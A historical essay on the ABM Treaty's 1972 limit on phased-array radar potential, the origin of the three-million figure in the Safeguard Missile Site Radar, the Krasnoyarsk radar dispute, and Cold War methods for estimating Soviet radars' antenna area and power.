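By then both governments were in a hurry. Nixon was due in Moscow in May, and Semenov told Smith that he had never seen preparations like those the Soviets were making for the visit. Another Soviet delegate hoped to finish in Helsinki by 15 May, with both agreements complete "to last comma". But issues remained on 19 May, when Kissinger (1972) wired Smith that Moscow had complained about the delegation's slowness in resolving them, and that the President wanted a final agreement by 24 May, two days before the eventual signing.

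At some point in those last five weeks, the "smallest ABM radar" became three million watt-square-meters. Smith's April message contains no figure, and the agreed statements give only the figure itself, so neither shows who proposed it, what calculation it was based on, or whether the other side had first asked for something else. Officials in Washington may have made the decision in writing, since the State Department's *Kissinger's Secret Trip to Moscow and Aftermath, April 19–May 17, 1972* lists three further sets of presidential instructions from those weeks, numbered 164, 166 and 167. Nitze and Shchukin, who had discussed the subject before, may instead have settled it between themselves.

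| Date | Proposal or agreement | Radars it covered | Value | Rule above that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 1971 | American proposal | phased arrays outside the ABM system | 1 million | build only if the other side agrees |
| 23 March 1972 | American fallback for silo defenses | ABM radars at those sites, except four Safeguard radars | 1 million | do not build |
| April 1972 | Soviet offer | phased arrays outside the ABM system | the smallest ABM radar | do not build |
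| 26 May 1972 | Agreed Statement F | phased arrays, with exceptions | 3 million | do not deploy |

### The value of the smaller Safeguard radar

The phrase "smallest ABM radar" was imprecise. Many of the radars that guided interceptors at Moscow were dishes, and comparing a dish with a phased array would have started a new argument, so the negotiators tied the figure to an American radar instead. Under Agreed Statement B, as printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, the potential of the smaller of the two large phased arrays allowed at a silo site, which was the MSR, "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million".

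The words "is considered" mean that the two governments agreed to treat the MSR's value as three million, without declaring that anyone had measured it. Statement F used that value to cap phased arrays outside the ABM system. The value also capped the eighteen lesser radars at a silo site, because Article III required them to be weaker than the smaller of the two large ones. This cap was three times the value Nixon had proposed in March.

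*Missile Site Radar*, a chapter of the Safeguard project history, gives the width of the MSR's antenna but not the transmitter's mean power, and it leaves the detailed comparison of performance with specification to a classified supplement. The agreed value therefore can't be checked directly against the real radar, but one can calculate the mean power it implies. Each of the MSR's four round antenna faces was "about 13 feet" across. At exactly 13 feet, or 3.96 meters, a face has an area of 12.3 square meters, and dividing three million by 12.3 gives a mean power of about 243 kilowatts. If the face was really 4.1 meters across, which still counts as about 13 feet, its area was 13.2 square meters and the implied mean power is about 227 kilowatts.

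Either answer is believable, being more than twice the mean power of Millstone Hill and well under half that of one of the detection radars at Thule. The MSR's transmitter combined two very large vacuum tubes, called klystrons, so each would have supplied about 120 kilowatts. According to the project history, klystrons for this frequency band had managed only about a tenth of the MSR tube's average power when development began, and the finished radar ran at a higher average power than any other in its band. At full power, sparks formed in the metal pipes that carried the radio waves to the antenna. A spark could melt the copper wall, and the copper particles set off more sparks, until the engineers made the system cut each pulse short as soon as a spark formed. This evidence fits a figure in the low hundreds of kilowatts, but it would also fit 150 or 400.

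The calculation also depends on how many of the MSR's antenna faces are counted. The radar had four faces but only one transmitter, which switches could connect to a different face in a fraction of a second. Dividing three million by the area of one face gives the 243 kilowatts above, while dividing it by the area of all four, about 49 square meters, gives only 61 kilowatts. The definition in the agreed statements uses the term "antenna area" without specifying whether it means one face or all four. One face is the more natural reading, because only one could transmit at a time.

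Even with the faces settled, the radar did not have one fixed value. When one of its two klystrons failed, the MSR kept running at half power on the other, which would have cut its power-aperture product to about 1.5 million until someone replaced the tube. Agreeing on a value made such questions unnecessary. It also meant that the United States did not have to publish the true power of a radar it was still building, and that the Soviet Union did not have to trust an American figure.

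The negotiators may have rounded the MSR's actual product to three million, or they may have agreed on three million as a ceiling through bargaining and then declared the MSR equal to it. The April offer favors the first explanation, since the Soviets had accepted the radar as the yardstick before any figure appears in Smith's account, and the implied power is about what one would expect. The phrase "for purposes of the Treaty" suggests that the MSR's actual product was not exactly three million. I cannot conclude more than this without knowing the MSR's true mean power.

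### What physics settled and what it did not

The physics of radar search determined which quantity to limit and showed that tripling it would increase range by about a third, but it did not determine where to set the limit. For that, the negotiators looked to a radar that already existed as a design and a concrete structure, and whose size was the result of earlier decisions.

The MSR began in 1963 as a modest tracking radar, meant to stand near the short-range interceptors and assist a much larger main radar, the Multifunction Array Radar. In May 1965 the Army's planners decided that the MSR should be able to operate by itself, and the new design needed five times the average power. A year later they required it to handle still more targets. The MSR could then handle a whole engagement, and the larger radar was dropped from the program. If the planners had kept the original design, with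 an antenna of the same size, the "smallest ABM radar" of 1972 would have had a product of about 600,000, and the Soviet offer would have produced a ceiling lower than the one the Americans had first asked for.

The MSR's product of power and antenna area could easily have been larger. From late 1968 to early 1970, engineers studied a version with a wider antenna for longer range. They did not install it, but they changed the building so that it would fit, and mounted the North Dakota antenna inside a removable ring to leave room for a larger one. The project history does not give the planned width, but an antenna 50 percent wider would have had 2.25 times the area and, with the same transmitter, a product of nearly seven million watt-square-meters.

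The level of the ceiling therefore followed from decisions that American engineers and planners had made for other reasons, mostly in the 1960s. The United States trusted the MSR to run a missile defense engagement, which is good evidence that three million watt-square-meters was enough for that purpose, at least in a radar designed for it. The level was therefore not arbitrary, but the MSR's example does not show that a radar with one or two million would have been useless to a defense.

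The original American figure was a third of the value later assigned to the MSR, which would have left a margin for this doubt. The final rule had no such margin because it allowed either country to build an air-traffic radar with exactly the potential assigned to the MSR.

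## The exempt radars and the dispute over Krasnoyarsk

Agreed Statement F limited phased-array radars to three million watt-square-meters, with five exceptions. A radar that detects missiles thousands of kilometers away will normally exceed that limit, so for the largest radars the exceptions mattered more than the number. In 1983 the United States found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft, and the two governments argued about it for six years.

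### The five exceptions

The exception for permitted ABM sites covered the PAR in North Dakota and Don-2N, a pyramid just north of Moscow with an antenna face on each of its four sides. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that Don-2N became fully operational in about 1989.

The Soviet Union tested a radar that Americans called Flat Twin many times at Sary Shagan, where the treaty's exception for test ranges allowed it. In 1987 it moved parts of one to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus, and the United States declared a violation, although the equipment was not working. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the American reasoning in instructions that President Reagan approved in August 1988 for the delegation to a review of the treaty. The charge depended on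 the radar's location and test history, not its power-aperture product.

The United States used the early-warning exception for PAVE PAWS, a group of radars that watch mainly for missiles fired from submarines. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The State Department explained in 1972 that this made them less useful for defending the interior. Each PAVE PAWS radar covers 240 degrees, or two thirds of the horizon. If the Soviets asked how such a radar could be said to face "outward", the American delegates in 1988 were to answer that the wide view kept down the number of sites.

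Podvig cites the Soviet Dnestr radars at Balkhash in Kazakhstan and Mishelevka near Irkutsk as an example of space-tracking radars. They dated from 1967, before the treaty, and each had two antenna faces 200 meters long and 20 meters high. The usual American example of a radar for verification is Cobra Dane. The US Air Force built it in the 1970s on Shemya, an island toward the western end of the Aleutians, to watch Soviet test missiles come down on and around the Kamchatka peninsula.

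The treaty did not restrict where space-tracking or verification radars could be built. A government that wanted a very large phased-array radar deep inside its territory, away from its ABM site and test ranges, therefore had to say it was for one of these two purposes.

### Test instruments and the 1978 statements

Radars that take measurements during weapons tests raised a similar problem, because measuring a warhead in flight is much like tracking one for a missile defense. The treaty had created a US-Soviet body for such questions, the Standing Consultative Commission. On 1 November 1978 its two commissioners initialed an agreement on what counted as testing a radar "in an ABM mode", and they excluded radars that a country built and used only as test instruments. On its own, this exclusion would have let either side build a large radar anywhere and call it an instrument.

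The commissioners dealt with this in matching statements the same day. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, spoke for the United States, and Ustinov (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, for the Soviet Union. They reused the figure of three million to decide where test instruments could stand:

| Type of test instrument | Where it could stand |
|---|---|
| Phased array above three million | only on the agreed ABM test ranges |
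| Phased array of three million or less that measures strategic missiles in flight | on those ranges, or at places toward which a country fires strategic missiles in tests |
| Phased array of three million or less that does not measure them | anywhere |
| Any other radar | anywhere |

For test instruments, a large product led to a definite restriction on location, which satellites could check. This was a better rule than the one for space-tracking radars, which could be any size and built anywhere. But it applied only to radars that were really test instruments, and the two sides could disagree about which ones were. The United States had moved a radar known as the SMR around its Kwajalein range, and the Soviets complained because the treaty banned mobile ABM radars. The United States answered that the SMR was an instrument, so the ban did not apply.

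Buchheim and Ustinov also agreed that ABM, early-warning, space-tracking, verification and test radars can all track strategic missiles during normal operation. Seeing a radar track a missile would therefore not reveal which kind of radar it was. They left doubtful cases to the Commission.

### Radars that look alike

Early warning and space tracking both require a radar to find small, fast objects above the atmosphere at long range. According to Podvig, the first two generations of Soviet early-warning radars were modified from radars designed to watch satellites, and Western analysts called both kinds Hen House. Under the Soviet plan of 1972 for a new warning system, the radars would also track objects in orbit.

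Early warning and missile defense were no easier to separate. Don-2N helped defend Moscow and also sent data to the Soviet early-warning network. After shutting down the rest of Safeguard, the United States kept the PAR as an early-warning radar and renamed it PARCS. The 1988 delegates had orders not to compare the technical parameters of PAVE PAWS with those of PARCS, presumably because the comparison would have helped the Soviets argue that PAVE PAWS was good enough for an ABM system.

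By then the Soviets had proposed sorting radars into types by their parameters and characteristics. The American delegation had instructions to reject this. The instructions predicted that comparing features visible to satellites would give "only ambiguous conclusions" and would not reliably separate ABM radars from early-warning ones. In the American view, each radar had to be judged together with the other systems around it. This position is remarkable because the United States had itself asked for a numerical limit on radars in 1971, but the two are consistent. The limit was a way to identify which radars were worth disputing, and determining their purpose required other evidence.

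One visible feature that did help was the tilt of the antenna. A phased array works best straight ahead and less well toward the sides, so its builders tilt the face toward the part of the sky that matters most. National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by American photo analysts, compares the angles:

| Soviet radars | Tilt of the antenna faces |
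|---|---|
| Hen House, early-warning version | 20 degrees |
| Hen House, satellite-tracking version | 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, in combination |
| Dog House and Cat House, which managed the Moscow defense | 25 degrees |
| Don-2N, for guiding interceptors at Moscow | 30 degrees |

Tilted at 20 degrees, a Hen House radar could follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. The satellite-tracking version needed its additional faces to follow an object all the way across the sky. The table distinguishes satellite tracking from early warning quite well, but it is much less useful for distinguishing early warning from missile defense, which differ by only five or ten degrees.

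### The discovery and the Soviet explanation

An American satellite photographed the new radar at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk, in July 1983, when it was already half built. Photo analysts estimated that construction had started two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay in finding it to cloud and the long northern nights. Podvig dates the decision to build it to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a series of new early-warning radars.

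The Krasnoyarsk station had separate buildings for transmitting and receiving, 840 meters apart, like others that the Soviet Union was building at Pechora in the north and Lyaki in the south. It stood about 760 kilometers from the nearest border. Its antennas pointed northeast, across Siberia, and were tilted 20 degrees. The analysts judged that it was for early warning and would close a gap in Soviet coverage.

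If they were right, the radar was illegal, since it was neither on the border nor facing outward. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a newspaper account of a leaked secret report, describes the exchange that followed in the Standing Consultative Commission. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, raised the issue and asked the Soviets to stop building the radar. The Soviet commissioner, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar's mission was to track objects in space, including Soviet crewed spacecraft during flight and landing. He added that it would help verify that both countries were keeping their obligations in outer space. He was therefore claiming both of the exceptions that had no rule about location.

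Ellis replied that the radar could not do these jobs properly. Its location and the direction it faced prevented it from seeing Soviet spacecraft enter orbit or land. The 1988 instructions added that it might track some satellites in medium and high orbits, but that they would seldom pass through its field of view and other Soviet radars were better at tracking them. It would also miss the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. Its tilt suited watching the horizon, as an early-warning radar must, rather than looking up into space.

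The Soviets explained the tilt by saying that the antenna's "electrical axis" would point to a different elevation from its face. This is possible in principle, because a phased array need not center its search on the direction its face points. Nobody could check the claim from a photograph of an unfinished building, but it did not explain why the designers had not tilted the face toward the sky they wanted to search.

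The Soviet explanation had some truth to it. Podvig says the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space, as the other new warning radars did, but he thinks it should have counted as an early-warning radar because it was of the same type as those at Pechora and Lyaki (Gabala in his account). The Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 1984 that the dispute came down to interpreting intent. That was a fair description of the rule, but by then most of the evidence about intent pointed to early warning. The design alone proved little because it could do both jobs, while the radar's location and direction were much harder to explain as choices for space tracking.

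### The visit of 1987

The Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior officials invited a group of Americans to visit the station at the start of September 1987. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that the group included three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. They were the first Westerners on the site. In four hours they walked through several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought home samples of the concrete.

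The visitors found cheap materials and poor workmanship. Downey said the building would be condemned in the United States. The walls had no reinforcement against a nuclear blast. The visitors thought the station was at least two years from completion and unlikely ever to be usable in a missile defense, and they concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

Those last three words matter because Statement F did not settle whether an unfinished radar counted as deployed. The State Department rejected the conclusion and repeated that the Soviets had to take the radar down. A few months later, in the Gomel case, the United States held that building a base for a radar counted as starting to deploy it. This approach made sense for radars that take years to build. If a violation began only when the radar was switched on, the other side would lose the warning time the rule was meant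 to provide.

The visitors learned more about what the radar could do than about whether it was legal. Its weak walls were evidence against a role in fighting a nuclear war but not against a role in early warning, and an early-warning radar at that location violated the treaty.

### What the radar could have done in a missile defense

American officials and commentators disagreed for years about the radar's military purpose. The most alarming interpretation was that it would be the "battle manager" of a future nationwide defense, tracking incoming warheads and assigning interceptors to them. Powell's July 1988 memorandum to Reagan, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, encloses a letter in which twenty senators argued for this interpretation. They pointed out that the radar would be very powerful, that it stood near important missile bases, and that its inland position gave up at least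 six minutes of warning. They implied that a country that only wanted warning would have put it on the coast.

The argument about the six minutes is weaker than it looks. A lawful site would have been in far northeastern Siberia, a long way from the main railways, where building is slow and expensive. An American official who regarded the radar as a serious violation still told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that the Soviets could have complied at "somewhat higher cost". Saving money would explain the location without any plan for a national defense, and it also fits the poor construction. Podvig adds that the gap was not very dangerous, since the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike. Soviet planners may not have thought closing the gap was worth much money.

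The radar's wavelength also made it a poor choice for managing a battle. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 meters for radars of this type, which puts them in the VHF band. Safeguard's engineers had moved the PAR out of that band to keep nuclear explosions from blinding it, and the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been vulnerable to the same blinding.

The CIA took an intermediate position. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that CIA officer Lawrence Gershwin told Congress that the radar's tracking data could "feed an ABM system" by helping other radars direct interceptors. He cautioned that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build one. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that such radars were vulnerable to direct attack and possibly to nuclear blackout, and that analysts disagreed about how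 suitable this one was. Richard Perle of the Defense Department stressed instead that large phased arrays were the foundation of any territorial defense.

Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, had been inside the radar and thought it was most likely for early warning, and not very good at it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* accepted this but argued that the other visitors had inferred too much from the crumbling concrete. After a Soviet first strike, the column argued, the counterattack would be ragged, and even a mediocre radar that did not survive for long might help against it. This scenario is possible, but it would justify suspicion of almost any large radar in the Soviet Union, so it is weak evidence about the purpose of the one at Krasnoyarsk.

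The Krasnoyarsk radar was probably an early-warning radar in an illegal location, with some limited use for missile defense if the Soviet Union had built the rest of a defense system. Either an early-warning radar or an ABM radar at Krasnoyarsk would have violated the treaty, so establishing a violation did not require determining the radar's purpose.

### The Soviet admission

Soviet officials knew their case was weak. In an internal note dated 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the early-warning rule because its antenna faced inward (Katayev 1986). He also wrote that the Americans disputed the "numerous explanations" about space.

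The Soviet Union publicly kept to its explanation while privately looking for a trade. It stopped construction in October 1987. The following month, six senior officials sent the leadership a set of options in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987). One option was to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same with its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could remove the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The officials dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, which suggests that they did not think the same of the accusation about Krasnoyarsk.

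The United States was replacing old radars at Thule and Fylingdales with large phased arrays. Both stations were outside American territory, where the treaty allowed no new early-warning radars. The United States argued that the treaty had accepted the two stations as they existed in 1972 and did not forbid modernizing them. In 1988, when the Soviets objected to the potential of the new radars, the American delegates replied that this was "not relevant", because legitimate early-warning radars could exceed three million watt-square-meters. The American case was stronger than the case for Krasnoyarsk because the stations were older than the treaty, but it still depended on whether a completely new radar at an old station counted as a new deployment, which the treaty's text did not specify.

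The United States refused any trade. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 to call for the radar to be dismantled, as Reagan later reminded Congress. In the summer of 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend all or part of the treaty. According to Powell's memorandum, most thought the radar qualified, because its construction had already used up part of the warning time the treaty was supposed to guarantee. But no agency wanted to suspend anything, and some feared that a declaration without consequences would look weak. At the review that August the American delegation threatened to consider such a declaration and demanded that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations. Removing the equipment would not be enough, presumably because the Soviets could have put it back.

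In October 1988 Moscow tried once more to save the buildings by handing them to the Academy of Sciences for an international space research center (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). Gorbachev finally agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the station unconditionally. On 23 October Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that a station "the size of an Egyptian pyramid" had violated the treaty (The Harvard Crimson, *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw*, 1989). He said Gorbachev's government had taken four years to establish this. That is hard to believe, because Katayev had written it down in 1986 and Shevardnadze had signed the paper on bargaining options in 1987. The government had probably needed most of that time to decide what to do.

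Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). It was unpopular. In January 1991 a Soviet newspaper printed readers' letters, translated in FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991). One reader wanted to house people from the Chernobyl area at the site, another proposed a center for observing UFOs, and a third asked why the Americans had not dismantled their Greenland radar in return. The gap in radar coverage to the northeast remained until after the treaty had lapsed. *Early warning*, an online survey of Russia's radars, lists a newer radar in operation in 2026 at Yeniseysk, Podvig's name for the Krasnoyarsk site.

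### How little the exact product mattered

Neither government's case depended on a precise power-aperture product for Krasnoyarsk. The radar never operated, so it had no mean power to measure, but the finished radar would clearly have exceeded three million watt-square-meters. Podvig gives its receiving antenna as 80 by 80 meters, or 6,400 square meters. With that area, a mean power of 470 watts reaches the limit, and ODonnell's airport radar emits 735 watts. Using the transmitting antenna instead, at 30 by 40 meters, raises the necessary power only to 2,500 watts, far less than a station of that size would be built to emit.

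The twenty senators wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar would have about ten times the power of each of the twelve smaller radars in the full Safeguard plan. If by "power" they meant potential as the treaty defines it, this comes to 30 million watt-square-meters. If they meant emitted power, then ten times the MSR's estimated 240 kilowatts, multiplied by the area of the receiving antenna, gives 15 billion. The second figure is 500 times the first, but the radar violated the treaty under either reading.

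The Krasnoyarsk radar's location, direction and resemblance to other early-warning radars decided the case. Satellites, including non-secret ones, could photograph all three. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reports that in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the station from a Swedish commercial company that appeared to confirm the American charge.

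## Estimating a radar's power and antenna area from outside

Agreed Statement F did not require either country to declare its radars' power or antenna area, so each had to estimate the other's with its own satellites and listening stations. Area was easier to estimate because a large phased array is a building with a sloping face, which satellites could photograph for years during construction. Mean power was harder because the transmitters are indoors and a radar under construction emits nothing.

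### The power at which a radar crosses the limit

Dividing three million by the antenna area in square meters gives the mean power, in watts, at which a radar reaches the treaty's limit. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from the treaty documents, but it shows how much an analyst needed to know about the transmitter.

A face 30 meters square has an area of 900 square meters and reaches the limit at about 3.3 kilowatts, roughly what a kitchen oven draws. That would be half a watt per antenna element if the face had as many elements as the PAR. Nobody would build a radar that large to emit so little power, so a good photograph of the face is nearly enough to show that a radar exceeds the limit. Some doubt remains because the building might hold a radio telescope, or a receiving antenna whose transmitter is somewhere else.

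A radar with a 13-square-meter face, about the size of one on the MSR, would reach the limit at about 230 kilowatts. One 100-kilowatt transmitter like Millstone Hill's would put it at less than half the limit and three would put it well over, but a photograph of the face would look the same in both cases.

| Antenna | Area (square meters) | Mean power at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One face of the MSR, about 4 meters across | 13 | 230 kilowatts |
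| A face 10 by 30 meters | 300 | 10 kilowatts |
| A face 30 by 30 meters | 900 | 3.3 kilowatts |
| Dog House, transmitting antenna | 2,460 | 1.2 kilowatts |
| Dog House, receiving antenna | 11,600 | 260 watts |

A 10 percent error in the antenna's area changes the power at which the radar would exceed the limit by about 10 percent. For the larger antennas in the table, it doesn't matter whether that power is 260 watts or 290.

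### Measuring the face

American analysts measured Dog House, a Soviet radar southwest of Moscow, at least three times over two decades. The radar was exempt from the three-million limit because it was part of Moscow's missile defense, but declassified reports of the measurements show how well the method worked.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) was the first to measure the radar at Naro-Fominsk, when it was still a framework with parts of the face attached. NPIC's *Suspect AMM Phased-Array Radar, Naro-Fominsk (Moscow Area), USSR* (1964) gives each of the radar's two faces an area of 113,750 square feet. The analysts cautioned that the measurements might change because they had only preliminary data on the satellite's orbit, which they needed to work out the scale of the pictures.

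The CIA's *Naro Fominsk Probable ABM Phased Array Radar Complex* (1967) put the area at 124,830 square feet, nearly 10 percent more than the 1964 estimate. By then the analysts had compared results from four large-scale satellite missions. They gave their horizontal error as 5 feet or 3 percent and their vertical error as 5 feet or 5 percent. If both errors were at their worst and in the same direction, the area would be off by about 8 percent, so the 1964 figure falls just outside the range the later analysts considered possible.

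| Date | Reported size of one receiving face | Area (square meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | about 325 by 350 feet | 10,600 |
| 1967 | about 345 by 365 feet | 11,600 |
| 1983 | 122 by 122 meters | 14,900 |

The last row comes from CIA's *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities*, and its estimate is 28 percent larger than the second row's. The radar had probably not grown, because 122 meters is 400 feet, the width the 1967 analysts gave for the whole structure, including the end walls and a border around the antenna. Misidentifying which part of the building was the antenna could therefore cause a much larger error than measuring it imprecisely.

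Photographs taken during construction helped with these estimates. The 1967 analysts watched the builders fill a steel grid of 20-foot squares with layers of material from the top down. The builders first installed vertical rods about five feet wide, then thick blocks ten feet square. The face would need roughly 1,200 of these blocks. The builders also added a smooth border 20 feet wide around the edge, which the analysts judged had nothing to do with the radar's operation. A covering later hid these details. The analysts had little detail on the transmitting antennas until one excellent photograph showed two rows of elements inside one of them, with a 30-foot gap between the rows.

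Satellites often passed over the Dog House radar at the wrong moment. Its northwest face was in deep shadow on the clearest passes, and other passes had cloud or a poor camera angle. Some of the best evidence about the framework came from photographs taken on the ground.

### Viewing angle and resolution

A building's length is easier to measure from overhead than the height of a sloping face. A face that measures h along its slope and leans back from the vertical by an angle e appears only h × sin e deep from straight above. Dog House leaned back 25 degrees, so its slope of about 345 feet would appear about 146 feet deep. An analyst who knows the angle can divide that depth by sin e to recover the slope, but would get 563 feet by assuming 15 degrees, or 254 feet by assuming 35.

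Errors of that size did occur. NPIC's *Hen House Antenna Radar Site 1 Antimissile Test Center Sary-Shagan, USSR* (1964), a report on the first Hen House radar, gives an accuracy of only plus or minus 10 degrees for the slopes of the roof. Its horizontal measurements were good to 5 feet, about half a percent of the structure's 890-foot length, and its vertical ones to 10 feet. But the slope on the antenna side ran only about 40 feet down from the ridge, so an error of 10 feet was a quarter of the total.

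Analysts could estimate a structure's height from pictures taken at a slant, by comparing two pictures taken from different positions, or from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. For a large vertical screen near the same Hen House, NPIC relied almost entirely on the shadow and estimated a height of about 110 feet, warning that the figure was approximate.

These methods sometimes failed. At Olenegorsk, in the far northwest of the Soviet Union, analysts had large-scale photographs of two more Hen House antennas and could reliably measure the length of each face, which was over 800 feet. But according to NPIC's *Dual Hen House-Type Activity Near Olenegorsk, USSR* (1965), they could not determine the overall height or the slope of the faces, so they had no figure for the area. For the treaty's purposes, a rough guess would have been enough. A face 250 meters long and only 5 meters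 high would reach the limit at 2.4 kilowatts.

Poor resolution (the size of the smallest detail a picture shows) also limited what analysts could tell about a radar's face. They first saw the Sary Shagan radar in U-2 photographs from April 1960, when its face had 40 light-colored panels. By June 1963 six dark panels had appeared in one section, and later the whole face was black. CIA's *Angarsk Electronics Site* (1964), which compares the known Hen House sites, says analysts could not confirm from newer, relatively excellent satellite photographs whether the black face still had separate panels. It also lists the face as 780 feet long in an 890-foot building, so using the building's length would have overstated the antenna's by 14 percent.

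The intelligence agencies tested how much sharper photographs would help in analyzing radars. For CIA's *The Analysis of Radars as a Function of Photographic Ground Resolution* (1969), researchers built models of nine mobile radars and photographed them at six levels of detail. Six photo interpreters, working in pairs, described what they saw. Radar engineers who did not know the designs then answered up to 13 questions about each radar. At the poorest resolution, 71 percent of their answers were complete. This rose to 78, 88 and 90 percent at the next three levels, with no further gain at the two sharpest.

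The exact resolutions remain secret, and photographing models outdoors is easier than photographing radars in Siberia, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well real satellites would do, though the pattern is still informative. The engineers identified every radar's function from the worst pictures, but even with the best ones they could give complete answers about frequency for only six of the nine radars. The researchers suggested using intercepted signals to determine frequency instead. None of the 13 questions was about how much power the radar emitted.

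A fixed error in feet matters most for small antennas. With an error of 5 feet either way, a round face estimated to be 13 feet across could be 8 to 18 feet across, with an area of about 5 to 24 square meters. The power at which it would reach the treaty's limit could then be between 130 and 640 kilowatts. An analyst would therefore have had a poor estimate of the radar's area and no estimate of its power.

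### Electricity and cooling

A radar cannot emit more power on average than it draws, so its electricity supply sets an upper bound on its mean emitted power. This bound could show that a small radar complied, since one with 13 square meters of antenna and a 200-kilowatt supply could not reach three million watt-square-meters. It is much less useful for proving a violation, which requires a lower bound on that power.

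A station's electricity supply was only a rough guide to the power its radars emitted. At the American station at Thule, the four detection radars would have emitted about 6 or 7 percent of the power that the whole station needed. Other designs might emit a much smaller or larger share.

It was also hard to tell which electricity went to the radar. The 1967 CIA analysts found a substation beside Dog House, fed by a 220-kilovolt line, with places for five transformers, three of them occupied. But the substation also sent power along a buried cable to a missile launch site more than ten miles away, and the builders were adding two 110-kilovolt circuits that led off to the south. The analysts could identify only one supply to the radar itself, a buried line of 6 to 10 kilovolts, and photographs of a buried line show little about how much current it carries. They also could not rule out a second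 source nearby.

The Hen House site near Angarsk, in southern Siberia, posed a similar problem on a larger scale. In 1964 the CIA analysts saw foundations for towers that would probably carry two 110-kilovolt lines, which can deliver tens of megawatts. The site was to have at least three pairs of antennas, housing and a water plant, so the supply would have allowed almost any plausible transmitter.

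Analysts had more success with this kind of evidence when studying nuclear plants. In CIA's *Decryption of a Picture*, an analyst collects data on power stations and transmission lines near known or suspected Soviet atomic sites, while economists estimate how much electricity the surrounding region would ordinarily use. Subtracting that estimate from the total gives the amount the atomic plants used. This worked because a plant's output of fissionable material was directly proportional to the electricity it used. A radar's output has no such fixed proportion to its electricity use, and a radar uses far less power than a uranium enrichment plant, so the amount would easily be smaller than the error in the subtraction. CIA's *Power Plants at Sary Shagan and Balkhash, USSR* shows that one of the two power stations near the Sary Shagan range had a copper smelter attached, and that smoke from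 both hid some of the details.

Cooling equipment is another clue, because a transmitter turns much of its electricity into heat. Dog House's transmitter and receiver were about 8,000 feet apart, with three cooling towers at the transmitter site and two at the receiver site. As the receiver emitted nothing, its towers presumably cooled computers and other electronics. An analyst who attributed all the cooling at a site to the transmitters would therefore have overestimated their power. The halls behind the antennas were even less informative. The transmitter building at Dog House was 665 feet long and 200 feet wide, and nobody could tell from above how much of it was filled with transmitter tubes. The Americans who walked through the Krasnoyarsk station in 1987 had a rare chance to see inside such a building.

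People who had worked on the equipment could also help. Gray's *Crystal Balls and Glass Bottles* describes a 1952 interview near Frankfurt with a German engineer whom the Soviets had put to work at the Svetlana factory in Leningrad. The engineer told American officers about a project to develop an unusually large radar tube for wavelengths of a meter or more. It was to have very high peak power and transmit for an unusually large fraction of the time. Multiplying the peak power by that fraction gives the tube's mean power. A radar's total mean power would also depend on the number of tubes, which the engineer could hardly have known years before the radar existed.

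### Listening to the Moon

A finished radar announces its power every time it transmits. For a pulsed radar,

mean power = peak power × pulse length × pulses per second

and a receiver in the beam can measure the timing of the pulses directly. But the radars in question were deep inside the Soviet Union, and their signals traveled in straight lines out into space, so listening stations beyond the border could not normally hear them.

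Eliot's *Moon Bounce Elint* (short for "electronic intelligence") explains how American intelligence got around this by using the Moon as a mirror. Long-range radars search close to the horizon, and when the Moon rose or set through a radar's beam, it reflected some of the signal back to Earth. The reflected signal was more than a million billion times weaker than the one an airplane would have received ten miles from the radar. Picking it up required antennas about 150 feet across, and very few were available.

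Western listeners first heard Hen House by luck in 1962, when its signal reflected off the ionized cloud from a Soviet nuclear test. The US Navy detected the signal reflected off the Moon in January 1964, and a CIA project using Stanford University's antenna at Palo Alto followed in August 1965. The Moon was in the right place for both the Sary Shagan radar and Palo Alto for only about 18 hours a month, and the radar was often switched off. The Soviets sometimes tracked the Moon for as long as half an hour, apparently for practice, which made the task easier. The CIA also had a project called Melody to catch radar signals bouncing off Soviet missiles in flight.

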